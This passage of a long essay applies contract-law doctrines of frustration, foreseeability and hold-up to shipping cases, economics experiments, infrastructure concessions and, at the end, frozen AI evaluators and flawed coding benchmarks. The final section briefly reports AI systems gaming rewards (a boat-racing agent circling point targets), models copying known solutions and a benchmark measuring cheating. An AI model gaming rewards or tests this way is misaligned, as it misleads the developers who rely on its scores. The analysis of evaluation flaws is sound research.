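*The Eugenia* (Court of Appeal, 1963) raised both self-induced frustration and foreseeability. A Russian trading company chartered the ship in 1956 to carry iron and steel from the Black Sea to India. Quimbee's *Ocean Tramp Tankers Corp. v. V/O Sovfracht (The Eugenia)* reports that both sides considered during negotiations that the Suez Canal might close. Each proposed a term to deal with this, but they could not agree on one and left it out.

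The contract did include a war clause, which barred the charterers from taking the ship into a dangerous zone without the owners' consent. They took it into the canal anyway, just as fighting began, and the blockage trapped it. They then claimed that the charter was frustrated.

Lord Denning held that the charterers could not rely on the ship being trapped, because their own breach had caused it. He therefore considered what would have happened if they had obeyed the clause. The ship would have had to go round the Cape of Good Hope, making the whole trip 138 days instead of 108 without harming the cargo, and he did not think that this was a radically different voyage. Courts can use the same method in other cases of partial fault by setting aside the effects of what the claimant did and asking whether the rest of the change would have been enough to justify relief.

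Lord Denning said that even a foreseen event can frustrate a contract if the contract makes no provision for it. Parties who discuss a risk but fail to agree on it are then in the same position as parties who never thought of it. The remark did not affect the result, since the charterers lost in any case.

Lord Wright had been more sceptical in the trawler case. Both sides knew about the licensing law when they renewed the charter in 1932, at a hire 25 per cent lower than before. The Canadian appeal judges thought that Maritime National Fish had taken the risk of not getting a licence, because it agreed to those terms without asking for a clause to protect it. Lord Wright did not decide the point, but he doubted that a court should add a condition that the parties, knowing the risk, could have written themselves.

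The two views are easier to reconcile if a contract's silence counts as evidence of who accepted the risk. A company that unconditionally promises to pay hire, knowing that it may not get a licence, has probably accepted that risk. The silence in *The Eugenia* is harder to interpret, because each side had refused the other's wording and neither had agreed to bear the loss.

### A tanker held at Karachi

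Lord Justice Rix treated foreseeability as a matter of degree in *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel*. After an oil tanker ran aground near Karachi in 2003 and broke in two, Tsavliris, a salvage company, chartered the *Sea Angel* for up to 20 days to help take off the oil.

The work was finished by 9 September, and only a three-day trip to the return port remained. But the port authority refused to let the ship leave and demanded about $11 million, mostly because of the pollution, although the *Sea Angel*'s own dues were roughly $16,000. The ship did not leave until 26 December, after a Pakistani court had ordered its release, the wrecked tanker's insurers had made a deal with the port, and the ship's operators had asked the court to punish the port's officials for contempt.

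Tsavliris argued that a delay of that length, set against three remaining days, must frustrate the charter. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Rix thought that comparing the two periods was only a starting point and that a court should also look at:

- the terms of the contract and its context
- what the parties knew, expected and assumed about risk when they signed
- the nature of the event
- what the parties could reasonably have calculated, after the event, about the chances of future performance

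Several of these counted against Tsavliris. A charterer who hires a ship by the day normally bears the risk of delay, so ending the charter would have moved the whole loss to the owner. The *Sea Angel* had finished the job Tsavliris hired it for, and the dispute was only about who would pay for the wait. A local court could probably rule on the detention within four to six weeks. Tsavliris's managing director had expected from the start that a negotiated release would take about three months.

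Unreasonable detention by a port was also a known risk of salvage work, and the industry's standard terms made some provision for it. Rix did not think this settled the matter alone, because most events are foreseeable to some degree. According to *Chitty on Contracts*, a standard English textbook that he quoted, a court will generally infer that an event does not frustrate the contract if the parties actually foresaw it, though evidence of a contrary intention can displace the inference. If they could have foreseen the event but did not, the inference is weaker, and it arises only if any person of ordinary intelligence would have regarded the event as likely.

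The length of an interruption can matter more than its type. In *Tatem v. Gamboa* (1939), the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War chartered a ship for 30 days, and a Nationalist ship seized it after two weeks. The judge was willing to assume that the parties had contemplated a seizure, but not one lasting nearly two months, and held that the seizure had frustrated the charter. A long enough strike can also frustrate a contract, even one with a strike clause.

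The word "unforeseeable" therefore has different effects in different contexts. Suppose merchants would have put the chance of an event at one in ten. At those odds, the event is probably not "unforeseeable" under the GAFTA clause in *ADM v Inerco*, so the seller would get no relief under that clause. The same odds probably would not bar a claim of frustration, though the claimant would still have to show a radical change.

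Rix also asked whether the result would be just, as a "reality check" on the answer the other factors suggested rather than as an extra test. He accepted that courts have no general power to release people from hard bargains. McLauchlan (2013), in *"Frustration" in the Court of Appeal*, thinks the check might have changed the outcome of *Planet Kids v Auckland Council*. The council had agreed to buy out a childcare centre on land it needed for a road, and the centre burned down before the deal was complete. The Court of Appeal released the council from paying, although it had in substance got everything it wanted. New Zealand's Supreme Court later reversed the decision.

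A test with so many factors is fairer than a single ratio of days, but its outcome is harder to predict, and a shipowner and a charterer have to decide what to do long before a judge applies it.

### Ending without anyone's act

In English law, frustration ends a contract "forthwith, without more and automatically", as Bingham put it, so strictly speaking nobody invokes it. A court that finds frustration rules that the contract ended on some past date, whether or not either side noticed.

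In *Hirji Mulji v. Cheong Yue Steamship* (1926), the parties had chartered a ship from March 1917, but the British government requisitioned it first. The owners asked whether the charterers would still take the ship when the government released it, and the charterers agreed. By the time the government released it in 1919, the charterers no longer wanted it. The Privy Council held that they did not have to take it, because the charter had ended in 1917 and the parties could not have continued it without making a new contract.

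After a serious breach, by contrast, the other side can choose between ending the contract and holding the party in breach to its promise. Article 62 and most force majeure clauses also require notice, so everyone at least knows that someone is claiming relief.

The best reason for the automatic rule is that it stops a party from speculating at the other's expense. If a shipowner could choose whether a requisition ended a charter, it could wait to see where freight rates went and end the charter only if they rose. The rule gives neither side that option, but it leaves both unsure whether they still have a contract.

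In a 1919 case about another requisitioned ship, which Rix quotes, Lord Sumner said that "Rights ought not to be left in suspense" until later events show how long a delay lasted. The court must ask what the parties could reasonably have concluded from the probabilities at the time. Later events can still help show whether a forecast was sensible, and in *The Sea Angel* they supported the judge's view that legal action would work.

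This makes delays much harder to deal with than fires. The owners of the music hall knew on 11 June 1861 that their contract was over. Tsavliris first argued that its charter had ended on 19 September, then that it had ended on 13 October. The trial judge thought the talks had not clearly failed until 17 October, and that the contract was still in force even then.

### The price of getting it wrong

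A party that claims relief and treats a contract as finished when it is still binding usually commits a repudiation, a refusal to perform that puts it in breach and lets the other side end the contract and claim damages for the whole lost bargain. Lord Sumner suggested that self-induced frustration might have the same effect.

Tsavliris stopped paying for the *Sea Angel* after 18 September and did not return it until 1 January. At $13,000 a day, the unpaid hire for those more than a hundred days came to about $1.35 million, about five times the hire for the original 20-day job.

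Honesty is only a partial defence for a party who wrongly claims relief. In *Woodar v Wimpey* (1980), a buyer of land tried to withdraw under a contract term that did not apply. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that this was not a repudiation, because the buyer was relying on the contract rather than refusing to be bound by it. That reasoning helps less when someone claims frustration and stops paying, because he is arguing that the contract has ended.

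A builder can also make the opposite mistake of carrying on after the contract is frustrated. The contract price then no longer applies, and the builder must ask a court for a reasonable one, as the builders at Fareham hoped to do. If market rates have fallen, that price will be lower than the agreed one.

Parties can limit the damage by keeping their legal dispute separate from performance of the contract. The agency and its landlord did so by asking for a ruling in advance. Wijsmuller and Lauritzen agreed in April 1981 to move the rig by barge and tug without giving up their claims, and it travelled between July and October. They then litigated for the rest of the decade over who should bear the extra cost. This approach works only if both sides cooperate, and a party that benefits from the deadlock may refuse.

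### Seven systems side by side

The table compares English frustration with the main alternatives from earlier sections.

| | Who may claim | Must performance continue meanwhile? | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English frustration | Either party, unless it caused the event | Not if the contract has ended, but stopping is a breach if it has not | A court or arbitrator, looking back | Automatic discharge |
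| American impracticability | The party whose performance has become impracticable, if not at fault | That party may stop at its own risk; a seller must share out what it can supply | A court or arbitrator | Discharge, or suspension if temporary |
| Section 313 (Germany) | The disadvantaged party | In principle yes, though it can raise the claim as a defence if sued | A court, if the parties do not agree | Adaptation; otherwise withdrawal or notice |
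| Article 1195 (France) | The disadvantaged party, unless it accepted the risk | Yes, during the talks | A judge, if the talks fail | Revision or termination |
| UNIDROIT Principles | The disadvantaged party, unless it assumed the risk | Normally yes | A court or arbitrator, if the talks fail | Adaptation or termination |
| Article 62 (treaties) | A state that is party to the treaty, unless its own breach caused the change | Normally yes, for at least three months | The states themselves, unless they accept a court or arbitrator | Termination, withdrawal or suspension |
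| Typical hardship clause | The party in hardship | Usually yes | Whoever the clause names | New terms, or termination |

The claimant's own conduct matters in every row of the table. English law denies relief even to a carrier who chose reasonably among its customers, while an American seller who divides limited supplies fairly among customers can still get relief. Section 313 has no separate bar for fault, but German judges consider fault when they decide who should bear the risk.

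Either party can plead frustration, whereas under the hardship rules only the party hurt by the change can ask for relief. A shipowner that could earn more elsewhere can therefore plead frustration even though the event did it no harm. The rule against self-induced frustration prevents it from relying on an event it caused, but not on one that benefits it.

Whether a party must keep performing during a dispute depends mostly on the remedy. A judge who can revise a contract expects it to continue, so it makes sense for deliveries to go on while the parties argue about the price. That reason doesn't apply when a judge can only declare that the contract has already ended. The duty to keep performing also stops a supplier from using a stoppage as a threat.

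If performance continues until the court rules, the party in trouble bears the loss in the meantime and may go bankrupt before the ruling. Continuing also works badly where performance cannot be undone. UNIDROIT allows a party to withhold performance in extraordinary circumstances, and gives the example of a contractor building a plant that must meet new safety regulations. It would be pointless to build to the old standard while the parties discuss who pays for the new one.

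A neutral person usually rules on the claim, but there are exceptions. Option 3A of the ICC's hardship clause lets a party leave the contract before anyone rules, but both sides have agreed to this in writing, and a court can still award damages if the hardship was not real. A state that relies on Article 62 to leave a treaty faces that risk only if the other states have a court to go to. Without one, if the state leaves over their objections, their main remedy may be to leave too.

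## What economics says about excusing or revising contracts

One of Judge Wright's reasons for refusing the shipping company extra money in *Transatlantic* was that a shipowner is at least as able as its customer to insure against war. Economists have built a theory of excuse on that idea. A judge decides who pays for a loss that has already happened, but other firms learn from the ruling what to expect and adjust their prices and precautions. Economists therefore ask which rule would have been cheapest for the two sides together when they signed.

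### The cheaper bearer of the risk

The best-known answer comes from Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*. Richard Posner was then a law professor in Chicago and later became a federal judge. They argued that a court should excuse the promisor if the other side could have borne the risk more cheaply, and should otherwise enforce the contract. One side may be the cheaper bearer because it can do any of these things at lower cost:

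- prevent the event, or limit the damage
- estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost
- insure against the loss, either by buying a policy or by spreading it over many transactions

Suppose a farmer promises a dealer grain from his own field, and a drought destroys the crop. The farmer could not have prevented the drought, and his whole income depends on one place. The dealer buys from farmers in many regions and loses little from one bad harvest, so the court should excuse the farmer. But if the dealer promised grain to a mill, the dealer should find other grain or pay damages. Courts mostly reach these results already, because the rule in *Taylor v. Caldwell* protects the seller of a particular thing but not a seller of turpentine from no particular source.

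The law review article *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* quotes Posner and Rosenfield, who saw no functional distinction between impracticability and either impossibility or frustration. The question is the same whether the seller's costs have risen or the buyer no longer has a reason to buy.

Their test is harder to apply to the coronation cases. Neither Krell nor Henry could prevent the King's illness, and neither was better placed to predict it. But Krell still had windows to let when the King recovered, while the two days Henry had hired were now worthless to him, which is a reason to excuse Henry, as the court did. However, the steamboat's owners also still had a boat to hire out, and the court made Hutton pay. A defender of the theory could say that Hutton, as a businessman, could spread the loss over other trips. Without knowing how many trips he ran, it is hard to tell whether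 that explains the decision.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a foundry agrees to supply a pump maker with castings for €100,000. The castings normally cost €90,000 to make, but there is a 5 per cent chance that an energy crisis will add €100,000. The pump maker needs them badly enough to buy them even at that higher cost.

If the crisis happens, the law could respond in three ways:

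- **Strict enforcement:** the foundry delivers at €100,000 and bears the whole extra cost.
- **Discharge:** the contract ends, and the pump maker buys the castings for €200,000 from this foundry or another one.
- **Court adaptation:** a judge raises the price to €150,000, so each side bears half.

Somebody makes the castings in every case, so the expected extra production cost is always €5,000 (5 per cent of €100,000). The rules differ in two other costs.

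Carrying a risk is itself a burden. For example, a bank may charge more interest to a firm that one bad year could bankrupt. Suppose that carrying the risk of a €100,000 loss is a burden worth €4,000 to a small firm and €800 to a large one, and that halving the possible loss cuts each burden to a quarter. The burden falls by more than half because a firm may be able to pay €50,000 out of savings when €100,000 would close it.

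The other is the cost of disputes. Suppose nobody litigates under strict enforcement, because there is nothing to argue about. A dispute over discharge costs the two sides a total of €20,000. A dispute over adaptation costs them €40,000, because the judge also has to examine the foundry's accounts and set a price. With a 5 per cent chance of a dispute, the expected cost rises by €1,000 under discharge and €2,000 under adaptation.

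The expected joint cost then depends on who the parties are:

| | Small foundry, large pump maker | Large foundry, small pump maker | Both small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | €9,000 | €5,800 | €9,000 |
| Discharge | €6,800 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Court adaptation | €8,200 | €8,200 | €9,000 |

For a small foundry and a large pump maker, for example, discharge costs €5,000 for production, €800 for the pump maker's burden and €1,000 for disputes. The total of €6,800 is €2,200 less than under strict enforcement. Both sides can gain from the saving, because a foundry that does not carry the risk can quote a lower price.

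Adaptation is never the cheapest rule here on its own. It does best when both firms are small, because splitting a loss that would ruin either of them reduces the total burden. In that case, it would be cheaper than strict enforcement if the dispute cost less than €40,000.

The example assumes that the pump maker still wants the castings at the higher cost. If they were worth only €150,000 to it, making them for €190,000 would waste €40,000. Strict enforcement would not normally cause that waste, because the foundry could refuse to deliver and pay damages of €50,000, the difference between the castings' value to the pump maker and the contract price. That is less than the €90,000 the foundry would lose by making them.

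### Can a judge find the cheaper bearer?

Judges do not know which column of the table describes the case before them. If small foundries with large customers and large foundries with small customers are equally common, always enforcing the contract costs €7,400 on average, always discharging it costs €8,400, and always adapting it costs €8,200.

A judge could investigate each case and excuse the foundry only when the pump maker can bear the risk more cheaply. Including the cost of the dispute, the joint cost is €6,800 when the judge is right and €10,000 when the judge is wrong. This approach costs less than strict enforcement only if the judge is right more than about 81 per cent of the time.

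A judge may find it difficult to identify the cheaper bearer of the risk, because the reasons for choosing one party over the other can conflict. The foundry knows how much energy it uses, so it can estimate the loss better, but the pump maker may be able to insure against it more cheaply. The judge also assesses the risk after the crisis, when it probably seems more predictable than it was.

Defenders of the theory can reply that judges don't have to investigate every case. If a rule excuses farmers but not dealers, a court can apply it without evidence about anyone's insurance costs. Such rules are easy to apply, but they work only where the parties fall into familiar groups.

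George Triantis made a different objection in a 1992 article on unknown risks. Courts often justify an excuse by saying that the parties could not have allocated a risk they had never thought of. Triantis argued that parties can allocate such a risk as part of a broader one. The foundry may never have imagined that a war would close a particular strait, but it knows that energy can become expensive, and when it quotes a fixed price it takes on that risk whatever the cause. If so, the price already includes some payment for unforeseen causes, and a court that excuses the foundry lets it keep the payment without bearing the risk. The judge in *Canary Wharf v. EMA* reasoned similarly when he treated Brexit as one more cause of a tenant's departure, which the lease covered.

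This objection is strongest for ordinary losses with unusual causes and weaker for unusually large losses. A foundry that quotes a fixed price has probably thought about energy costs rising by a third, but it may have charged nothing for the chance that they rise tenfold. Triantis could answer that the foundry was free to cap its exposure, and that a judge has no good way to work out which risks the price covered.

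Firms that want courts to look for the cheaper bearer can write that into their contracts. Uri Benoliel, a law professor, studied commercial contracts between sophisticated firms to see whether they do. *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law* (Bayern, 2019) reports that most of the contracts left the traditional legal rule in place. None of the others mentioned the cheaper bearer, and few had terms that seemed consistent with that approach.

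This is evidence against the theory as an account of what firms want from courts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that firms give risks to whoever can bear them more cheaply, because they can do that without a general formula, by fixing a price or naming a field. Many firms probably also copy the standard clause without thinking about it.

### Hold-up

Economists' main reason for fixing terms is to protect each party from the other, rather than from wars or droughts. Suppose €40,000 of the foundry's €90,000 goes on moulds that fit only this pump maker's designs. Once the foundry has made them, the pump maker could demand to pay €60,000 for the castings instead of €100,000. The foundry would accept, because finishing the job costs only €50,000 more. It would lose €30,000 on the whole deal, but if it walked away it would lose the €40,000 it spent on the moulds.

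Economists call this hold-up. If a foundry expects hold-up, it will charge more or use general-purpose moulds that make worse castings. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) summarises the standard theory, in which both parties invest too little because each expects to share the benefits of its investment with the other side when they renegotiate.

A binding price removes the pump maker's threat, because the foundry can sue for the full amount. A generous law of excuse would bring some of the threat back. The pump maker could say its market had collapsed, ask to be excused, and offer to drop the claim in return for a discount, and the foundry might not be able to wait for a judge. This is a good argument for a high threshold for relief, and for requiring the claimant to keep performing during the talks.

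Hold-up matters a great deal for public services because a company cannot move a water main to another city. The World Bank study *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) describes the problem on both sides. A concession gives a private company the right to run a service, such as a waterworks or a railway, for a set number of years. Once the pipes are built, the government may be tempted to hold down the price the company can charge. Investors know this and want a higher return. Guasch reports that such risks can add two to six percentage points to the cost of capital. A five-point increase means that users pay 20 per cent more, or that investors offer the government 35 per cent less for the concession.

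The company can also hold up the government, because it knows its own costs much better than the officials do and the government cannot easily replace a water company mid-contract.

### An experiment with fixed and flexible prices

In 2008 the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed another reason for fixing terms. They argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. If it allows a range of prices, the seller may hope for a high one, feel cheated by a low one, and respond by doing the job badly in ways no court could punish. They called this "shading". A single fixed price avoids this grievance, but it may prevent trade if costs rise.

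Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested this on 328 students in Zurich, who played as buyers or sellers for real money. In each of 15 rounds, the computer put two buyers with two sellers. Each buyer wanted one unit and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. A round went as follows:

1. Each buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract.
2. The sellers competed for it in an auction. The price started at 35 points and rose until a seller accepted. In a rigid contract this became the price. In a flexible contract it became the lowest price the buyer could pay, and the highest was 140.
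3. The computer drew the seller's cost, which was 20 with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise 80.
4. If the cost was low, both contracts led to a trade. If it was high, the rigid price did not cover it, so there was no trade and each side received 10 points. Under a flexible contract the buyer could still trade by paying at least 95.
5. The seller delivered normal or low quality. Low quality reduced the value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller 5 points more.

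A seller who cared only about money would never deliver low quality, because low quality costs the seller more. Buyers should then prefer the flexible contract, which would earn them an average of 93 points, compared with 86 under the rigid one.

The students behaved differently:

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
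| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average payoff | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average payoff | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Under flexible contracts, buyers paid more but got worse quality. Sellers seldom punished buyers for a price of about 40 when the contract had fixed it, but often did when the buyer had chosen a similar price from a range.

Buyers earned about nine points more under rigid contracts than under flexible ones, and sellers earned about nine points less, so the total was about 96 in both cases. The rigid contract avoided most of the shading but lost the trades in which costs were high, and with these numbers the two effects cancelled out. The experiment therefore shows that a buyer can pay less under a fixed price without provoking the seller, but not that fixed prices make the parties better off together. Fehr and colleagues point out that other numbers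 could make the flexible contract more profitable for buyers.

The behaviour of individual sellers gives moderate support to Hart and Moore's theory. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 delivered low quality only under flexible contracts, as the theory predicts. Another 27 never delivered low quality, which fits both the theory and ordinary self-interest, while the behaviour of ten clearly contradicted the theory.

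In one of two further tests of this explanation, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, which left 95 as the only price the buyer could choose when costs were high. Sellers then delivered normal quality 95 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent, even though they were paid slightly less. This suggests that sellers minded the buyer's discretion more than the change in price. If that holds outside the laboratory, a clause that ties the price to an index should cause less resentment than one that tells the parties to negotiate something fair, provided that both sides accept the index.

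The other variation replaced the auction with a random device that set the terms. Prices were the same by design, but normal quality became less common under rigid contracts, falling from 94 to 84 per cent. Sellers seem to have accepted a low price more readily when competition had produced it. Many real contracts between a large buyer and a small supplier involve little competition, so a fixed price may protect less well against resentment in those contracts.

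The students could not renegotiate, and only sellers could shade. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later allowed informal agreements and renegotiation in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* and report that the central effect survived, although some new patterns of behaviour appeared. The stakes in the original experiment were also small. Students earned 59 Swiss francs on average for about two hours, and a company that stands to lose millions may be more willing to overlook an insult.

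### Concessions in Latin America

Guasch studied more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted a concession as renegotiated only if the parties changed it significantly in a way the contract had not provided for, so scheduled price reviews did not count. By that measure, the parties renegotiated 30 per cent of the concessions, or 41.5 per cent excluding telecommunications. The share was 74 per cent for water and sanitation, 55 per cent for transport and under 10 per cent for electricity.

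The renegotiations also came early, on average 2.2 years after the award and within four years in 85 per cent of cases, although the concessions were supposed to last between 15 and 30 years. The company asked for the change in 61 per cent of cases, the government in 26 per cent, and both together in the rest. Prices for users rose in 62 per cent of renegotiated concessions and fell in 19 per cent, and companies got more time to make promised investments in 69 per cent.

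Some of these changes were probably justified. Companies collected their revenue in local currency and often borrowed in dollars, so a devaluation such as Mexico's in 1994 could wreck a sound contract. But the large number of requests within the first few years suggests that many companies were exploiting their position. The difference between sectors also suggests this, because electricity and telephone companies usually had competitors, which made a threat to walk away less frightening.

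The Latin American concessions seem at first to contradict the Zurich experiment, in which sellers respected terms set by an auction. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46 per cent of concessions awarded by competitive bidding but only 8 per cent of those awarded by direct negotiation.

One explanation is that companies bid unrealistically low because they expected to renegotiate later. The parties reopened 60 per cent of the concessions awarded to whoever offered users the lowest price, but only 11 per cent of those awarded to whoever paid the government most. Guasch warns that an auction may select the company that is best at renegotiating. This could not happen in the experiment, because no price could fall below 35, which covered the seller's cost in the good case, and the computer enforced the contract. Direct negotiation also let companies get favourable terms from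 the start, so they had less reason to ask for more.

The concessions also suggest that a fixed term is worth little if nobody enforces it. The parties renegotiated 42 per cent of the contracts where a regulator capped the company's prices, compared with 13 per cent where prices followed costs so as to give the company a set return. A price cap leaves the company with more risk, and so more reason to reopen the deal, even though it looks more rigid. The parties renegotiated 17 per cent of contracts where a regulatory agency existed and 61 per cent where none did. These comparisons don't prove that caps or missing regulators caused the renegotiations, since water companies, for example, may have differed from the others in several ways. But the pattern fits hold-up theory, because a company gains most from threats when the government has weak institutions and no other supplier.

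### Coal contracts and the pandemic

American coal contracts are a useful comparison because both sides were usually experienced companies that expected to deal with each other for years. A mine and the power plant next to it depend on each other. Joskow's *Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts* (1988) studies how such contracts set prices.

According to the abstract of Joskow's working paper *Price control in long term contracts*, the vast majority of the coal contracts studied set prices in one of two ways. Under "base price plus escalation", the parties agree on a starting price and a formula that adjusts it as costs such as labour and materials change. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the mine's actual costs plus a profit. Escalation gives the mine a reason to cut costs, because it keeps any savings relative to the formula, but the formula may stop matching actual costs, as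 happened to Alcoa. Cost-plus avoids that problem but gives the mine little reason to control its costs.

Other terms in coal contracts dealt with what the formula missed. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that these contracts also tend to set minimum quantities and include clauses that reopen the terms at regular intervals. A scheduled reopening limits hold-up because neither side can time the renegotiation for when the other is most vulnerable.

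American utilities and their coal suppliers moved towards fixed prices and shorter contracts. About 90 per cent of the utilities' coal contracts had an escalation formula or a cost-plus price in 1979, but only 38 per cent did by 2000, and most of the rest had fixed prices. The same study reports that the average contract length fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to eight in the 1990s. A fixed price is less risky if it expires sooner, so the companies may have been choosing between adjusting the price and signing a new contract. But the coal market also changed a great deal over this period, and these figures alone are not enough to explain the switch.

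This evidence is mostly about clauses and private renegotiation. It does not show what happens when a country's courts become more willing to excuse or rewrite contracts, which is the question Posner and Rosenfield were trying to answer. The pandemic allows a comparison, because it closed similar shops at about the same time under different legal rules. German tenants, unlike English ones, could ask a court to adjust the rent. But most landlords and tenants settled privately, and governments were also paying subsidies and restricting evictions, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in rents came from contract law.

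## How a frozen evaluator stops fitting what it judges

The pump maker in the economists' example wanted to cut the price after the foundry had paid for its moulds, but the fixed contract price prevented that. AI developers freeze their evaluators for a similar reason. If a company could rewrite a coding test after seeing how its new model did, it could make almost any model look good.

Developers may freeze any of these:

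- a reward model, whose scores steer reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely
- a test suite, which runs the code a model has written and checks the results
- a rubric, which lists criteria and sometimes gives each one a weight
- an AI judge, meaning a language model that reads an answer and grades it
- written principles, such as "answers should be honest", which a person or an AI judge applies

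Freezing the evaluator also keeps scores from different months comparable and prevents the model being evaluated from changing the standard. If a reward model kept learning from the outputs it scored, training could gradually shift it towards accepting bad answers.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A reward function assigns a value to everything an AI system might do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it with a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps, because the parties presumably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

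Reward functions have gaps too. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

The two authors, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, match the reasons for the gaps on each side:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers do not foresee every side effect |
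| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money |
| A court could not observe or verify some events | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a judge to fill the gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |

The last two rows describe gaps that people leave on purpose because they expect to know more later. A developer who freezes an evaluator with no provision for reopening it still has all the gaps but can't fill them in either of these ways.

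Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and custom supply many of the terms missing from a contract, so the pea farmer doesn't need to write an exception for hurricanes. A test suite has no such background, so it marks an answer as a failure even when any reasonable person would excuse it.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Some evaluators have requirements that no model can reasonably meet. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass every one of a set of hidden tests. To build the benchmark, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older one and removed those they thought were unfair.

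They missed many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed.
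- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One original fix had dealt with three bugs. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

These shares amount to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass any of them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the slow progress of the previous six months may have been due more to the tests than to the models.

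The audit could not show whether the scores were too low overall, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, which is where overly strict tests appear. Tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be among the other 362 problems, which OpenAI did not audit in this way.

OpenAI also found that some models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning placed it in a particular version of the software. An unfair test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the fix over a better one that has not. (A model can also cheat, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench measures how often models do that.)

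OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 as broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249.

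Some broken tasks can still be passed. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, which could not have happened if 30 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

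According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also scored high by copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes, and the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for that reason.

A lawyer would probably call most of these flaws mistakes rather than supervening impossibility, because the tests were already unfair when the benchmarks came out. Similarly, the gravel in *Mineral Park* was under water before anyone signed, and the cladding on the Brighton school was dangerous before the new safety laws. A change in the software the tests run on would be a supervening event. OpenAI mentions that tests in the original SWE-bench could fail merely because of the Python version.

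If a software update broke a test last month, scores from before the update still stand, but a test that was always wrong makes every score since the benchmark came out unreliable, including those that companies have already used to compare models.

### When every model passes

A fair test can also stop being useful. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, according to the technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

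This resembles frustration of purpose. Krell could still have handed over his rooms on the day of the cancelled procession, and anyone can still run Tier 4 and get a valid score. But people ran it mainly to tell the strongest models apart, and it can no longer do that. Someone testing a small, cheap model is closer to Hutton, who could still have toured the fleet. The tier can still show whether such a model has caught up, or whether a new version of a strong model has got worse.

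An evaluator can lose its purpose well before models score 100 per cent. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. On the audit's figures, that ceiling may have been around 84 per cent.

Saturation does more damage in training than in testing, because training depends on differences between scores. Suppose an evaluator scores one answer 0.8 and another 0.5. Making the first answer one percentage point more likely, at the expense of the second, raises the model's expected score by 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003. If both answers score 0.9, the same change leaves the expected score unchanged, so training doesn't push the model toward either answer.

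*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Tencent, argues that a frozen evaluator stops fitting what it judges as models improve. Nearly all of a good model's answers are clear and helpful, so criteria such as "is it clear?" no longer separate them. In the researchers' system, a second model writes new yes-or-no criteria for each group of answers it reads, and is rewarded more for criteria that split the group. If a share *p* of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and zero when all of them do.

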